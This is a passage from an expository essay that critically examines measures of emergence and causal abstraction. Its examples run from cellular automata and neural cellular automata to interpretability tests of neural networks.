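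An approximate description is reliable over a long run only if its errors stay small. Near an attractor they may well stay small, because the system itself shrinks small disturbances, and training pushed the lizard towards being an attractor. Far from the attractor, the system doesn't reliably shrink errors, so a coarse rule that closely fits the finished lizard might mispredict the grid while the lizard is growing, or after damage unlike any in training.

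## Measures and tests for a higher-level description

A coarse-graining can be perfectly accurate and still be only a summary. The one that reduces rule 110 to the absence of 01010 is always correct, but it does not explain what the rule does. A better description might make causes and effects clearer than they are at the detailed level, capture information about the future that no single part carries, or stay accurate when someone intervenes in the system. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a measure or a test, and all of them have met serious objections.

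### Effective information

Effective information measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next one when an experimenter sets the present state at random. In 2013 Erik Hoel and colleagues began to use it as a test of emergence, and Hoel developed the argument in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016). If C is the state that the experimenter sets and E is the state that follows, effective information is

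EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who does not know which state the experimenter chose, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The difference is the mutual information between the chosen state and the next state. The experimenter chooses every state equally often, so this value depends only on the system's rule. Ordinary mutual information also depends on how often each state occurs in the data, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives this limitation as the reason for Hoel's measure.

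In an example system with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time, so H(E) is 2 bits. States 1, 2 and 3 each leave log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and state 4 leaves none. The average uncertainty, H(E | C), is therefore three quarters of 1.58, or 1.19 bits. Effective information is H(E) minus H(E | C), which is 0.81 bits.

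If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into a single state M, then M always leads to M, and 4 always leads to 4. When the experimenter sets each of these half the time, H(E) is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains, so effective information is 1 bit. The merged description has more effective information than the detailed one, which Hoel calls causal emergence. He compares it to sending messages over a noisy line, where a sender who avoids signals that the noise would scramble can get more through, up to a limit called the channel capacity.

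But the two calculations used different experiments. Setting M half the time, and dividing that half evenly among its members, means setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2. With those weights, the detailed description has H(E) = 1.79 bits and H(E | C) = 0.79 bits, so it also carries 1 bit. The extra 0.19 bits came from the difference in weights. Under matching weights, a merged description can never carry more information than the detailed one, because the detailed states determine the merged ones.

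The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly objected that mutual information is no higher at the larger scale. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for effective information averaged over the states a system actually visits, but replies that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation and that every other measure in its comparison rose. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Neither reply changes the arithmetic for effective information. The merged description of the four-state system points to a more informative set of experiments, but reveals no influence that the detailed description lacks.

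### Merging states that behave differently

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's merged variables lead to "interventions with significant ambiguity". Total cholesterol is a familiar case. It combines HDL and LDL, which affect heart disease differently, so the result of raising total cholesterol depends on which of them goes up. The four-state system avoids this problem, because states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically. Effective information can also rise when the merged states behave differently, as in this system:

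| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed description has 0.74 bits of effective information. Merging A and B raises it to 0.76, more than any other merger does. Hoel treats setting a merged state as setting each of its members equally often. A never leads directly to C and B leads there 20% of the time, so the merged state leads to C 10% of the time, which is true of neither member.

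Their other objection is that marginalization (skipping over intermediate steps) and abstraction (merging states) "do not commute". Under the merged rule, the chance of reaching C within two steps is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. In the detailed system it is 8% from A and 24% from B, an average of 16%. The answer depends on whether the analyst merges the states before or after running the system. An actual run may match neither figure. If the system has gone a long time without reaching C, it is in A about 65% of the time, and its chance of moving to C at the next step is about 7%.

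A defender could say that 10% is what an experimenter should expect without knowing whether the system is in A or B, which is reasonable if the experimenter considers both equally likely. But the merged description is then a claim about the experimenter's knowledge, which is weaker than the claim that the whole has causal powers of its own. The merger would fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's exact test for coarse-graining, because the merged state's future depends on whether the system is in A or B.

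### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with two quantities. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. For a system with n states,

determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n

specificity = H(E) / log₂ n

Hoel derives determinism and specificity from sufficiency, which is how reliably a cause produces its effect, and necessity, which is how rarely the effect occurs without that cause. He argues that over a dozen published measures of causation combine sufficiency and necessity in some way. Adding determinism to specificity and subtracting 1 gives a score from 0 to 1, which equals effective information divided by log₂ n.

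The four-state system scores 0.41 in the detailed description and 1 after the merger. With the weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the detailed score is 0.5, so a gain remains even when the two descriptions use matching experiments. Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often at each scale, but he cites the remaining gain in reply to critics of that choice. In this example, though, both descriptions now carry exactly 1 bit, and the whole gain comes from dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 for the detailed description and log₂ 2 = 1 for the merged one. The merged description carries the same information with fewer states. Hoel wants his measure to show more than good compression, but it is hard to see what else it shows in this case.

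The new version also drops the search for a single best scale. Hoel merges states step by step and credits each step with the rise in the score it produces. If several steps contribute, he calls the system complex, and he uses the entropy of their shares to measure how evenly they contribute. He compares two eight-state systems that each divide into two groups of four. In one, the states in each group are interchangeable, and the entropy is 1.67 bits. In the other, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, which adds structure at an intermediate scale, and the entropy is 2.07 bits. Hoel also discards mergers that misdescribe the system's dynamics. An exact version of that check would rule out merging A and B, which would answer part of Eberhardt and Lee's complaint.

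For a deterministic automaton, merging states gains little under either version. On the ring of 21 cells under rule 90, each row has one successor, which it shares with its 0–1 reversal. The 2²¹ rows therefore lead to only 2²⁰ different rows, and effective information is 20 bits. Merging each row with its reversal leaves 2²⁰ states, each with a different successor, so effective information stays at 20 bits and the 2.0 score rises from 20/21 to 1. The merger is exact, but it is unrelated to the triangles that make rule 90 interesting. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes in a system without noise or shared effects, though he argues that few scientific models meet those conditions.

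A sequence of mergers follows only one path through the possible descriptions, and even eight states allow 4,140 groupings. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, score every grouping and credit each one with its improvement over the best finer grouping beneath it. Their five-state example has one source state, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Five of its 52 groupings receive any credit, and the grouping into source, cycle and sinks, which a person would probably have chosen, receives the most. But Jansma and Hoel assume that the analyst knows every transition probability, and they keep the uniform weights at each scale. They offer a sampling method for larger systems, but nobody could write down the transition table of an NCA.

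### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) starts from the parts of a system instead of its states. Researchers often say that a network, a team of agents or a person working with an AI is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims mean different things in different fields, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them. They propose a common requirement that behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters for the task.

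The mathematics comes from partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. Suppose that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. Some of that information is redundant, because either source provides it. Some is unique to one source, and some is synergistic, available only from the two together. Writing I for mutual information, this gives

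I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The left-hand sides can be estimated from data, but there are four unknowns and only three equations. Someone has to define one of the unknowns, usually redundancy, before the rest follow. In easy cases the definition makes no difference, as long as none of the four amounts can be negative:

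| Case | I(X₁; Y) | I(X₂; Y) | I(X₁, X₂; Y) | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the exclusive-or of two coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y records the results of two separate coins | 1 | 1 | 2 | depends | depends |

When Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, as with a cell's two neighbours under rule 90, the whole bit is synergy. When X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same coin flip, the whole bit is redundant. When X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and Y records both, the equations only require redundancy and synergy to be equal. A popular definition sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), which here is 1 bit, so synergy is also 1 bit. Most people would call both zero, since each coin gives information only about itself.

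One test that Riedl and Rosas recommend looks for synergy in the information two parts carry about their joint future. Two memory cells that each store a random bit and never interact pass this test with a full bit of synergy, under both the minimum rule and Williams and Beer's original definition. A positive score therefore needs to be compared with the score of parts known not to interact. Riedl and Rosas recommend testing against specific null hypotheses and trying more than one definition. They say that the minimum rule suits Gaussian variables but may not suit others, and that no definition is best for every purpose because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. Many of the definitions agree in practice.

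### The practical criterion

In 2020 Rosas and colleagues extended the decomposition to systems that change over time and derived a test that doesn't require a definition of redundancy. Choose a macro variable V and measure how well it predicts its own future. Then subtract what each of the n parts predicts about that future by itself:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, V carries information about its own future beyond what the parts carry separately. If it is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive.

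Suppose ten cells take new random values at every step, but the parity of the row (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) never changes. Parity predicts its own future perfectly, which provides 1 bit of information if odd and even rows are equally likely at the start. No single cell provides any information about parity, so Ψ is 1. If instead all n cells hold copies of one lasting random bit, and V is that bit, V again predicts itself perfectly. But each cell also provides 1 bit about V's future, so Ψ is 1 − n, or −9 for ten cells.

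A negative score is correct for the copies, since nothing about them is synergistic, but copies can also hide synergy elsewhere. If each of the ten cells holds a copy of a lasting bit and a random value, the parity of the random values across the cells lasts, and V includes both the shared bit and the parity, then V carries 2 bits about its future. Each cell carries 1 of those bits, so Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is as synergistic as before. Living systems often hold information in many copies because copies protect against damage. The test is therefore most likely to miss synergy in large systems that are built to be robust.

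In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding back the information that the sum counted too many times. Their first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all the parts share. For the ten mixed cells this gives −8 + 9 = 1, the right amount of synergy, and for the ten plain copies it gives −9 + 9 = 0. Further corrections handle information that only some of the parts share, but they require more computation. Measuring what the parts share also requires a definition of redundancy, which brings back the problem that the original test avoided.

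A full decomposition is impractical for most systems. Two sources give four kinds of information, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352. Researchers usually analyse pairs or triplets and combine the results, or compute a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. Looking at pairs misses any synergy that needs three or more parts. In the row with lasting parity, no pair of cells carries any information about the parity, and neither does any set of nine. Ten two-valued cells also have 1,024 joint states, so a record of a few hundred steps leaves most of them empty, and mutual information estimated from so few observations tends to be too high. To correct for this, analysts often shuffle the data, recompute the score and subtract it from the original.

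Riedl and Rosas apply the idea to attention heads, to groups of agents playing a number-guessing game, and to people answering questions with an AI's help. In the study of people, they focus on questions the AI could not answer alone. People still did better on these with the AI than without it. Because the AI could provide almost no information about the right answers, Riedl and Rosas attribute the improvement to synergy. The AI may only have reminded people of things they already knew, but Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy too, because the knowledge appeared only when person and AI worked together.

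That reply follows from the definition, but it also shows that the definition is easy to satisfy. Every cell's update under rule 90 meets it if the starting row is random, but this doesn't show whether the row as a whole is organised. Riedl and Rosas present synergy as a necessary condition for emergent behaviour. It is useful as one because a claim of emergence can fail the test, but passing is much weaker evidence. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a part, which outcome and time interval they choose, and how they define redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine any of these choices.

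### Predicting is not intervening

Researchers also call a positive Ψ "causal emergence", but Ψ measures prediction. Sas and colleagues say that information measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms. For example, the ten cells with lasting parity might not interact at all. An external controller could give them new random values at every step, always with the same parity. The records would be statistically identical to those of a row whose cells maintain the parity among themselves, so Ψ would be 1 in both cases and could not distinguish self-organisation from external control.

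Intervening to flip one cell would tell them apart, which no amount of passive recording can do. The flip changes the parity. Cells that only preserve the existing parity will keep the new value, but the dealer will restore the old one at the next step.

Hoel makes a similar complaint about measures based on mutual information. He points out that in a ring of cells that copy one another, mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are, even though each cell fully determines the next whatever the start. His own measures specify interventions, so they are closer to causal claims. But using them requires knowing the system's response to every possible intervention, and Eberhardt and Lee's objection shows that averaging those responses can produce a number that matches none of them.

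### Swapping part of one run into another

Causal abstraction tests a particular hypothesis about how a system works rather than giving the system a score. The analyst writes a simpler causal model, specifies which parts of the detailed system correspond to its variables, and checks whether interventions on matching parts have matching effects. The test resembles the coarse-graining equation, but it also requires that the two descriptions still agree after the analyst changes a value mid-run.

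In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location inside itself, and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activity at that location. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity there with the saved activity. If the location holds x + y, the network should now return 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

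A result of 12 does not show whether the location holds x + y or y + z, because the network would also return 12 in the second case (1 + 5 + 6). Saving the activity from (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the network should then return 12 if the location holds x + y and 15 if it holds y + z. The hypothesis must therefore pass for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer could try them all. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the percentage of correct results, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

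Geiger and colleagues contrast interchange interventions with probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity, but an interchange intervention succeeds only if changing the activity changes the output in the predicted way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that experimenters can measure and set every value in a neural network exactly, which is a big advantage over studying brains or economies.

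The 2023 paper also extends the theory to quantities that the network spreads over many neurons, with several quantities sharing the same neurons. The analyst converts the activity into new coordinates with a reversible mapping, swaps one coordinate between runs, and converts back. Usually a learning procedure searches for a mapping that makes the hypothesis succeed. The extension makes the test much more widely usable, but the result also depends on how flexible the mapping is allowed to be.

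### Mappings that fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms. The proof requires fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and some activity in each layer must be able to produce each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons to match the variables of the algorithm.

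The proof works roughly because the activity in a layer identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can recover the input from that activity, calculate the proposed algorithm's variable, and store the value in a separate coordinate. When an experimenter swaps that value, the mapping can translate the result back into activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. The network therefore appears to run the algorithm even though the mapping performs the algorithm's computation.

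Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a learning procedure could find such mappings. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible mappings, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. This result goes beyond their proof, which assumes a network that solves the task.

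The paper also notes that its theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. In a separate experiment with a small network that compares pairs of inputs, one of three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with the flexible mappings, probably because those mappings were still not flexible enough. Unlike the flexible mappings, linear ones came close to perfect accuracy on the task with the names only once the model had been trained.

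Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again, but the restriction needs a justification. Many researchers assume that networks store information linearly, but there is good evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. A linear mapping might therefore miss real structure, while a flexible one might appear to find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between them. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, because if a hypothesis fits both equally well, the fit is weak evidence of what the network learned.

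Even without flexible mappings, an interpretation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to examine exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, subnetworks that reproduce the full network's answers on their own, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for exclusive-or. Both passed perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

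When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layer size from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these are toy systems. Larger models trained on richer data might allow fewer interpretations, but Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects this should explain why.

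One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued this in an earlier dispute, after critics warned that interventions can activate pathways a network does not normally use. They said an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This reply is convincing for controlling a system in conditions like those of the tests, but less so for predicting what it will do in new conditions, where two explanations that passed the same tests may give different predictions.

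Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter standards for explanations. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They think it is more promising to require an account of the parts an explanation leaves out, or to require the explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

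Because a cellular automaton's rule is local, it makes sense to require each macro variable to depend on one block of cells, with the same mapping for every block, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did. Early in a run, this requirement rules out the trick behind Sutter and colleagues' proof, because no block can contain information about cells too far away to have influenced it. This becomes less effective as the run continues and influence spreads across the grid. Each cell of an NCA holds 16 continuous numbers, so a single block could eventually carry a lot of information about the rest of the grid.

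## Experiments that open up trained cellular automata

A higher-level description of an automaton is easiest to judge when the automaton is meant to perform a task, because a good description should predict how well it does so. In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute used artificial evolution to produce automata that perform tasks. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield described early results in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata*, and Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das gave a fuller account in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*.

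### Deciding a majority without counting

The automaton starts from a random row of 149 cells joined into a ring. Within 298 steps, every cell must become 1 if most cells began as 1, and 0 if most began as 0. An ordinary program could count the cells, but each cell in this ring depends only on itself and three neighbours on each side, so information about the majority has to pass from cell to cell. A rule that makes each cell copy the majority of those seven cells got none of 10,000 random rows right, because it produces blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s whose boundaries then stop moving.

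Seven two-valued cells have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. Crutchfield and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 100 random rule tables and scored each one on 100 starting rows. It kept the 20 best tables and replaced the other 80 with new ones, made by splicing pairs of survivors together and flipping a few entries. It repeated this for 100 generations, and the researchers ran the search 300 times.

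In 11 runs the best rule gave the same answer to almost every row, so it was right half the time. In 280 runs the search found a crude shortcut. One such rule turns the whole ring to 1s unless the starting row contains a block of about eight 0s, which then spreads to fill the ring. Rules like this scored about 90% during the search, where many rows had a lopsided majority. The rule described here scored 66% on rows set by coin tosses, where the count is usually close. On rings of 999 cells it scored 50%, because a row that long almost always contains a block of eight 0s.

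Only nine runs found a better rule. The best of these rules scored 77.5% on 149 cells and still scored 72.8% on 999. Mathematicians have proved that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood can classify every row of every length correctly.

The better rules work by a kind of geometry. After a few steps the row divides into domains of three kinds: all 0s, all 1s, and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. The boundaries between them are the particles. Hordijk catalogued their speeds:

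| Left of the boundary | Right of the boundary | Speed in cells per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0s | 0 |
| 0s | checkerboard | 1, leftward |
| checkerboard | 1s | 1, rightward |
| 1s | checkerboard | 3, rightward |
| checkerboard | 0s | 3, leftward |

Where 0s lie to the left of 1s, a checkerboard forms between them and grows in both directions. Suppose the ring has a block of 60 zeros followed by 89 ones. The checkerboard's left edge crosses the 60 zeros in 60 steps and hits the stationary boundary on the far side. The collision produces a fast edge that moves right at three cells per step and leaves 1s behind it. By then the checkerboard's right edge is 120 cells ahead and moving right at one cell per step, so the fast edge catches it after another 60 steps. The two edges annihilate each other and leave a ring of 1s. If the block of zeros had been the longer one, the right edge would have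 hit the stationary boundary first and the ring would have ended as all 0s.

The rule therefore compares the lengths of neighbouring blocks, although no cell measures a length. It still gets more than a fifth of random rows wrong, probably because the sizes of the early blocks only roughly reflect the number of 1s.

### A model made only of particles

In *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) tested whether particles alone could account for an automaton's success rate. Their model simulates only particles, not cells. It places particles at random around the ring, calculates from their speeds which two will meet next, and replaces those two with the result of the collision. It repeats this until no particles remain or time runs out, and the domain left at the end is the answer.

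The model leaves out the steps before the row settles into domains and particles, about 12 for the best majority automaton. Its particles have no width and collide only in pairs, with instant results. When the outcome of a collision depends on its exact timing, the model samples the outcome at random, using frequencies counted in real runs.

Hordijk and colleagues compared ten automata with their models. Five came from successive stages of one evolutionary search on the majority task. The other five came from a search for rules that make all the cells switch between 0 and 1 in unison.

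| Stage of the search | Majority, actual | Majority, predicted | Synchronising, actual | Synchronising, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 52.9% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 74.5% | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 100% | 96.0% |

Most predictions are close, and the researchers could explain some of the misses. The last two synchronising automata have a zigzag domain that repeats every four cells, so it can never fill a ring of 149 cells, because 149 isn't divisible by four. The model doesn't account for this and sometimes ends in an all-zigzag state, which counts as a failure.

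This is good evidence that the particles carry out the computation. The particle model is a looser kind of coarse-graining than Israeli and Goldenfeld's, because it allows for chance and matches the automaton only approximately. But the comparison covers only the share of starting rows that come out right, so the model and the automaton could have similar shares while failing on different rows. Hordijk and colleagues also measured the model's starting mix of particles and its collision frequencies by running the automaton, rather than deriving them from the rule table, so they would have to measure them again for a new rule.

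### A parser trained with one bit

Unlike the majority automata, which have two states and visible domains, an NCA has continuous states and usually no visible particles. Wei trained one to judge whether a string such as id + id × id is a legal arithmetic expression, where id stands for any number or variable.

The network processes a string of L symbols on a grid of L × L cells. The cell in row i and column j receives the i-th and j-th symbols at every step and holds two numbers of its own, which start at zero. Each update applies two 3 × 3 filters in succession, so a cell's new values depend on cells up to two places away. The cell in the top right corner, which receives the first and last symbols, provides the output that classifies the string as legal or illegal. Training compared only one of that cell's numbers with the correct answer and set no target for any other number in the grid.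 The network has 18,658 parameters and trained on strings of at most 12 symbols for at most 24 steps at a time.

After about 2,000 rounds of training, the NCA classified strings of up to 12 symbols perfectly. It also scored 100% at every longer length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. The grid starts blank and fills with an ordered pattern that spreads from short stretches of the string to long ones. Wei named the pattern Proto-CKY, after the standard parsing algorithm. Wei argues that it amounts to syntactic processing because the NCA recognizes a language that no finite-state machine can, works on strings unlike those it trained on, and has an internal pattern that matches the grammar.

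The perfect score at length 1,000 supports the first of these reasons less than it seems to. A language is regular if it can be recognised by a finite-state machine, which reads a string one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory. Arithmetic with brackets is not regular, because brackets can nest to any depth and the machine would run out of memory for keeping track of them. Without brackets, an expression is legal if it begins and ends with id and alternates between id and an operator, which a machine can check with only three states. At each length, Wei tested 100 legal expressions without brackets and 100 illegal strings, so a machine that accepts only legal bracket-free expressions would also score 100%.

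The results from Wei's smallest network, which has 1,210 parameters, suggest the same thing. The network scored 97.4% on strings of up to 12 symbols, which include some brackets, but 100% on strings of 500 symbols.

The tests of nesting are more informative, and the main network failed them. It handled single brackets but not nested expressions such as ((id)), because the training strings rarely contained them. Wei then trained another copy with about 30% of its strings nested two to four deep. That copy handled purely nested strings up to depth 10 and mixed strings up to depth 7, both deeper than the four levels in its training, but its accuracy on long strings fell. Wei found the same trade-off in a transformer with about 166,000 parameters. After extra training on nesting, it reached depth 7, but its accuracy at length 100 dropped to about 75%.

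The depth results also depend partly on the layout of the grid. In (((id))), the first symbol should match the last, the second should match the second to last, and so on. The two symbols in each pair arrive at the same cell, and these cells lie on a straight line from the corner of the grid to its centre. Each cell can check its own pair and pass any error towards the corner. Matching brackets that are far apart in a string normally requires a memory, but this layout removes the distance between them. Wei acknowledges that the grid provides "a natural coordinate system". Although the cells interact only locally, they can receive input from distant parts of the string, and the corner cell's two symbols may be 999 places apart.

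### Matching the parsing chart

Wei compared the NCA's grid with CKY's chart, which marks the stretches of the string that are legal expressions on their own. For arithmetic, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Untrained networks averaged −0.09. The mean correlation across ten training runs from different random starts was 0.60. All ten runs produced an ordered pattern. Nine scored 100% at length 500, and the tenth scored 93.3%.

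For id + id × id, the chart looks like this, with 1 for a legal stretch:

| From ↓ to → | id | + | id | × | id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| id | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| + | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| id | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| × | | | | 0 | 0 |
| id | | | | | 1 |

Every 1 is in a cell whose two symbols are both id, and every such cell has a 1. This holds for any legal expression without brackets, and most of Wei's training strings had none. A cell could therefore fill in its chart entry from its own two symbols, without communicating with its neighbours. A grid of such cells would match the chart perfectly, so a correlation of 0.71 could come from the inputs alone. Comparing the grid with the best guess from each cell's two symbols would rule this out, unlike comparing it with an untrained network.

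The match is much weaker for the other context-free languages, which allow nesting. Wei reports correlations of 0.22 for strings of one kind of bracket, 0.25 for two kinds, and 0.22 for a miniature language with subject-verb agreement. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. In both bracket languages, the symbols at the ends of a stretch do not determine whether it is legal, so a high correlation would have been better evidence of parsing.

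Wei also measured how much the pattern varies across the half of the grid that corresponds to the chart. The variance was 0.101 to 0.204 for the four context-free languages, but only 0.003 and 0.005 for two regular ones, one with legal strings of all a's and the other with a's followed by b's. Wei concludes that the pattern appears only when a task requires hierarchy. But when a string is all a's, every cell receives the same input, so a flat grid would be expected anyway. The language with a's and b's is a fairer comparison, though its legal strings change symbol at most once. Training an NCA only on bracket-free arithmetic, which is regular but has varied strings, would separate the effect of hierarchy from that of variety.

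### What the interventions on the parser establish

Wei also intervened while the NCA was running. Half the test strings were legal, so guessing would score 50%.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add random noise to the grid once | 100% |
| Reset every cell to zero once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells' positions once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells' positions at every step | 54.0% |
| Freeze a random 30% of cells | 98.7% |
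| Freeze a random 50% of cells | 92.3% |
| Freeze a random 70% of cells | 84.7% |
| Freeze a random 90% of cells | 60.3% |
| Freeze the half of the grid that matches the chart | 85.3% |
| Freeze the other half | 100% |
| Freeze the diagonal | 92.7% |

Wei describes the recoveries as self-repair. Recovery from the reset is weak evidence of that, because the grid started at zero and every cell keeps receiving its two symbols, so the reset just restarts the calculation. Recovery from noise is slightly stronger evidence, since it shows that the NCA also reaches the right answer from other starting states. The lizard NCA of 2020 had a harder task when its makers cut parts away, because it received no input and had to rebuild the picture from what the remaining cells held.

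Freezing 70% of the cells lowers accuracy only to 85%, but this is not evidence that the parsing survived, because freezing the whole chart area gives the same figure. Wei calls this a "heuristic floor", meaning that the NCA can score about 85% without computing the chart at all, presumably because many of the illegal strings contain obvious errors. The results from freezing 30% and 50% of the cells are better evidence for redundancy, because accuracy stays above that floor.

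The most useful result came from freezing the other half of the grid, which did not affect the answer. The pattern there mirrors the one in the chart area, so it would correlate just as well with a mirrored chart. Only an intervention could show that just one of the two copies affects the answer.

Shuffling at every step cuts accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and 76% of the strings never settle. The NCA therefore depends on messages between neighbouring cells, and the two symbols in each cell are not enough. But this shuffling would disrupt any calculation that passes messages through a grid, so we cannot tell from this result what the messages contain. Wei says that the mechanism is not understood and that nobody knows what the cells encode.

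An interchange intervention could test whether the cell for a bracketed stretch of a string stores whether that stretch is legal. A researcher could run the NCA on two strings, one with a legal stretch in brackets and one with an illegal stretch in the same place, and hold the cell at the value it took in the other run. If the cell does store legality, the verdict should change as the grammar predicts.

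### Moving hidden states between automata

In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) moved whole sets of states from one automaton to another. Their NCA classifies handwritten digits and has about 9,800 parameters. Of each cell's 16 channels, one holds the image, ten hold scores for the digits 0 to 9, and five are hidden. They trained the NCA on 1 to 100 examples of each digit and repeated every experiment with 100 random seeds. It needed about four examples of each digit to pass 80% accuracy, while three other networks of the same size needed 10 or 11.

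They then trained a new NCA, the student, with help from a teacher NCA that had trained on the full set of digits. The teacher processed each image, and the student started with the teacher's values in its five hidden channels. When the student had this help for only the first half of training, and not in testing, it passed 80% with between three and four examples, a small improvement. When it had the help throughout training and testing, it did far better than any other network.

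In one version, the teacher was trained only on the digits 0 to 5, but its hidden channels helped the student classify all ten. The channels therefore hold something more general than a template for each digit in the teacher's training set. Guichard and Nichele suggest that they encode edges and crossings, based partly on how the channels look for the same digit at two sizes. But these images don't show that the classifier uses edges and crossings. The transfer result would be the same if the channels held some other general description of the strokes.

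Guichard and Nichele also conclude that the hidden channels have separate, specialised roles, because the similarity between pairs of channels averages about zero. But strong positive and negative similarities can cancel to give that average. Even dissimilar channels could share a role, just as two neighbours under rule 90 jointly determine a cell's next value. A more direct test would be to silence one hidden channel at a time and record which digits then go wrong.

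### Changing the rule to change the result

Researchers can also intervene on the rule itself. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for small changes to an NCA's network that would resize the picture it grows. Their network has 12,416 parameters and grows emoji on a 67 × 67 grid.

They used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of adjusting large language models. It leaves a layer's original weights W unchanged and adds a correction:

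W′ = W + βAB

In the simplest case, called rank one, A is a single column and B is a single row. The correction computes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs, using the weights in B, and adds it to the outputs in the proportions given by A. β sets the strength of the correction. For the two layers of this network, A and B together contain 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the parameter count.

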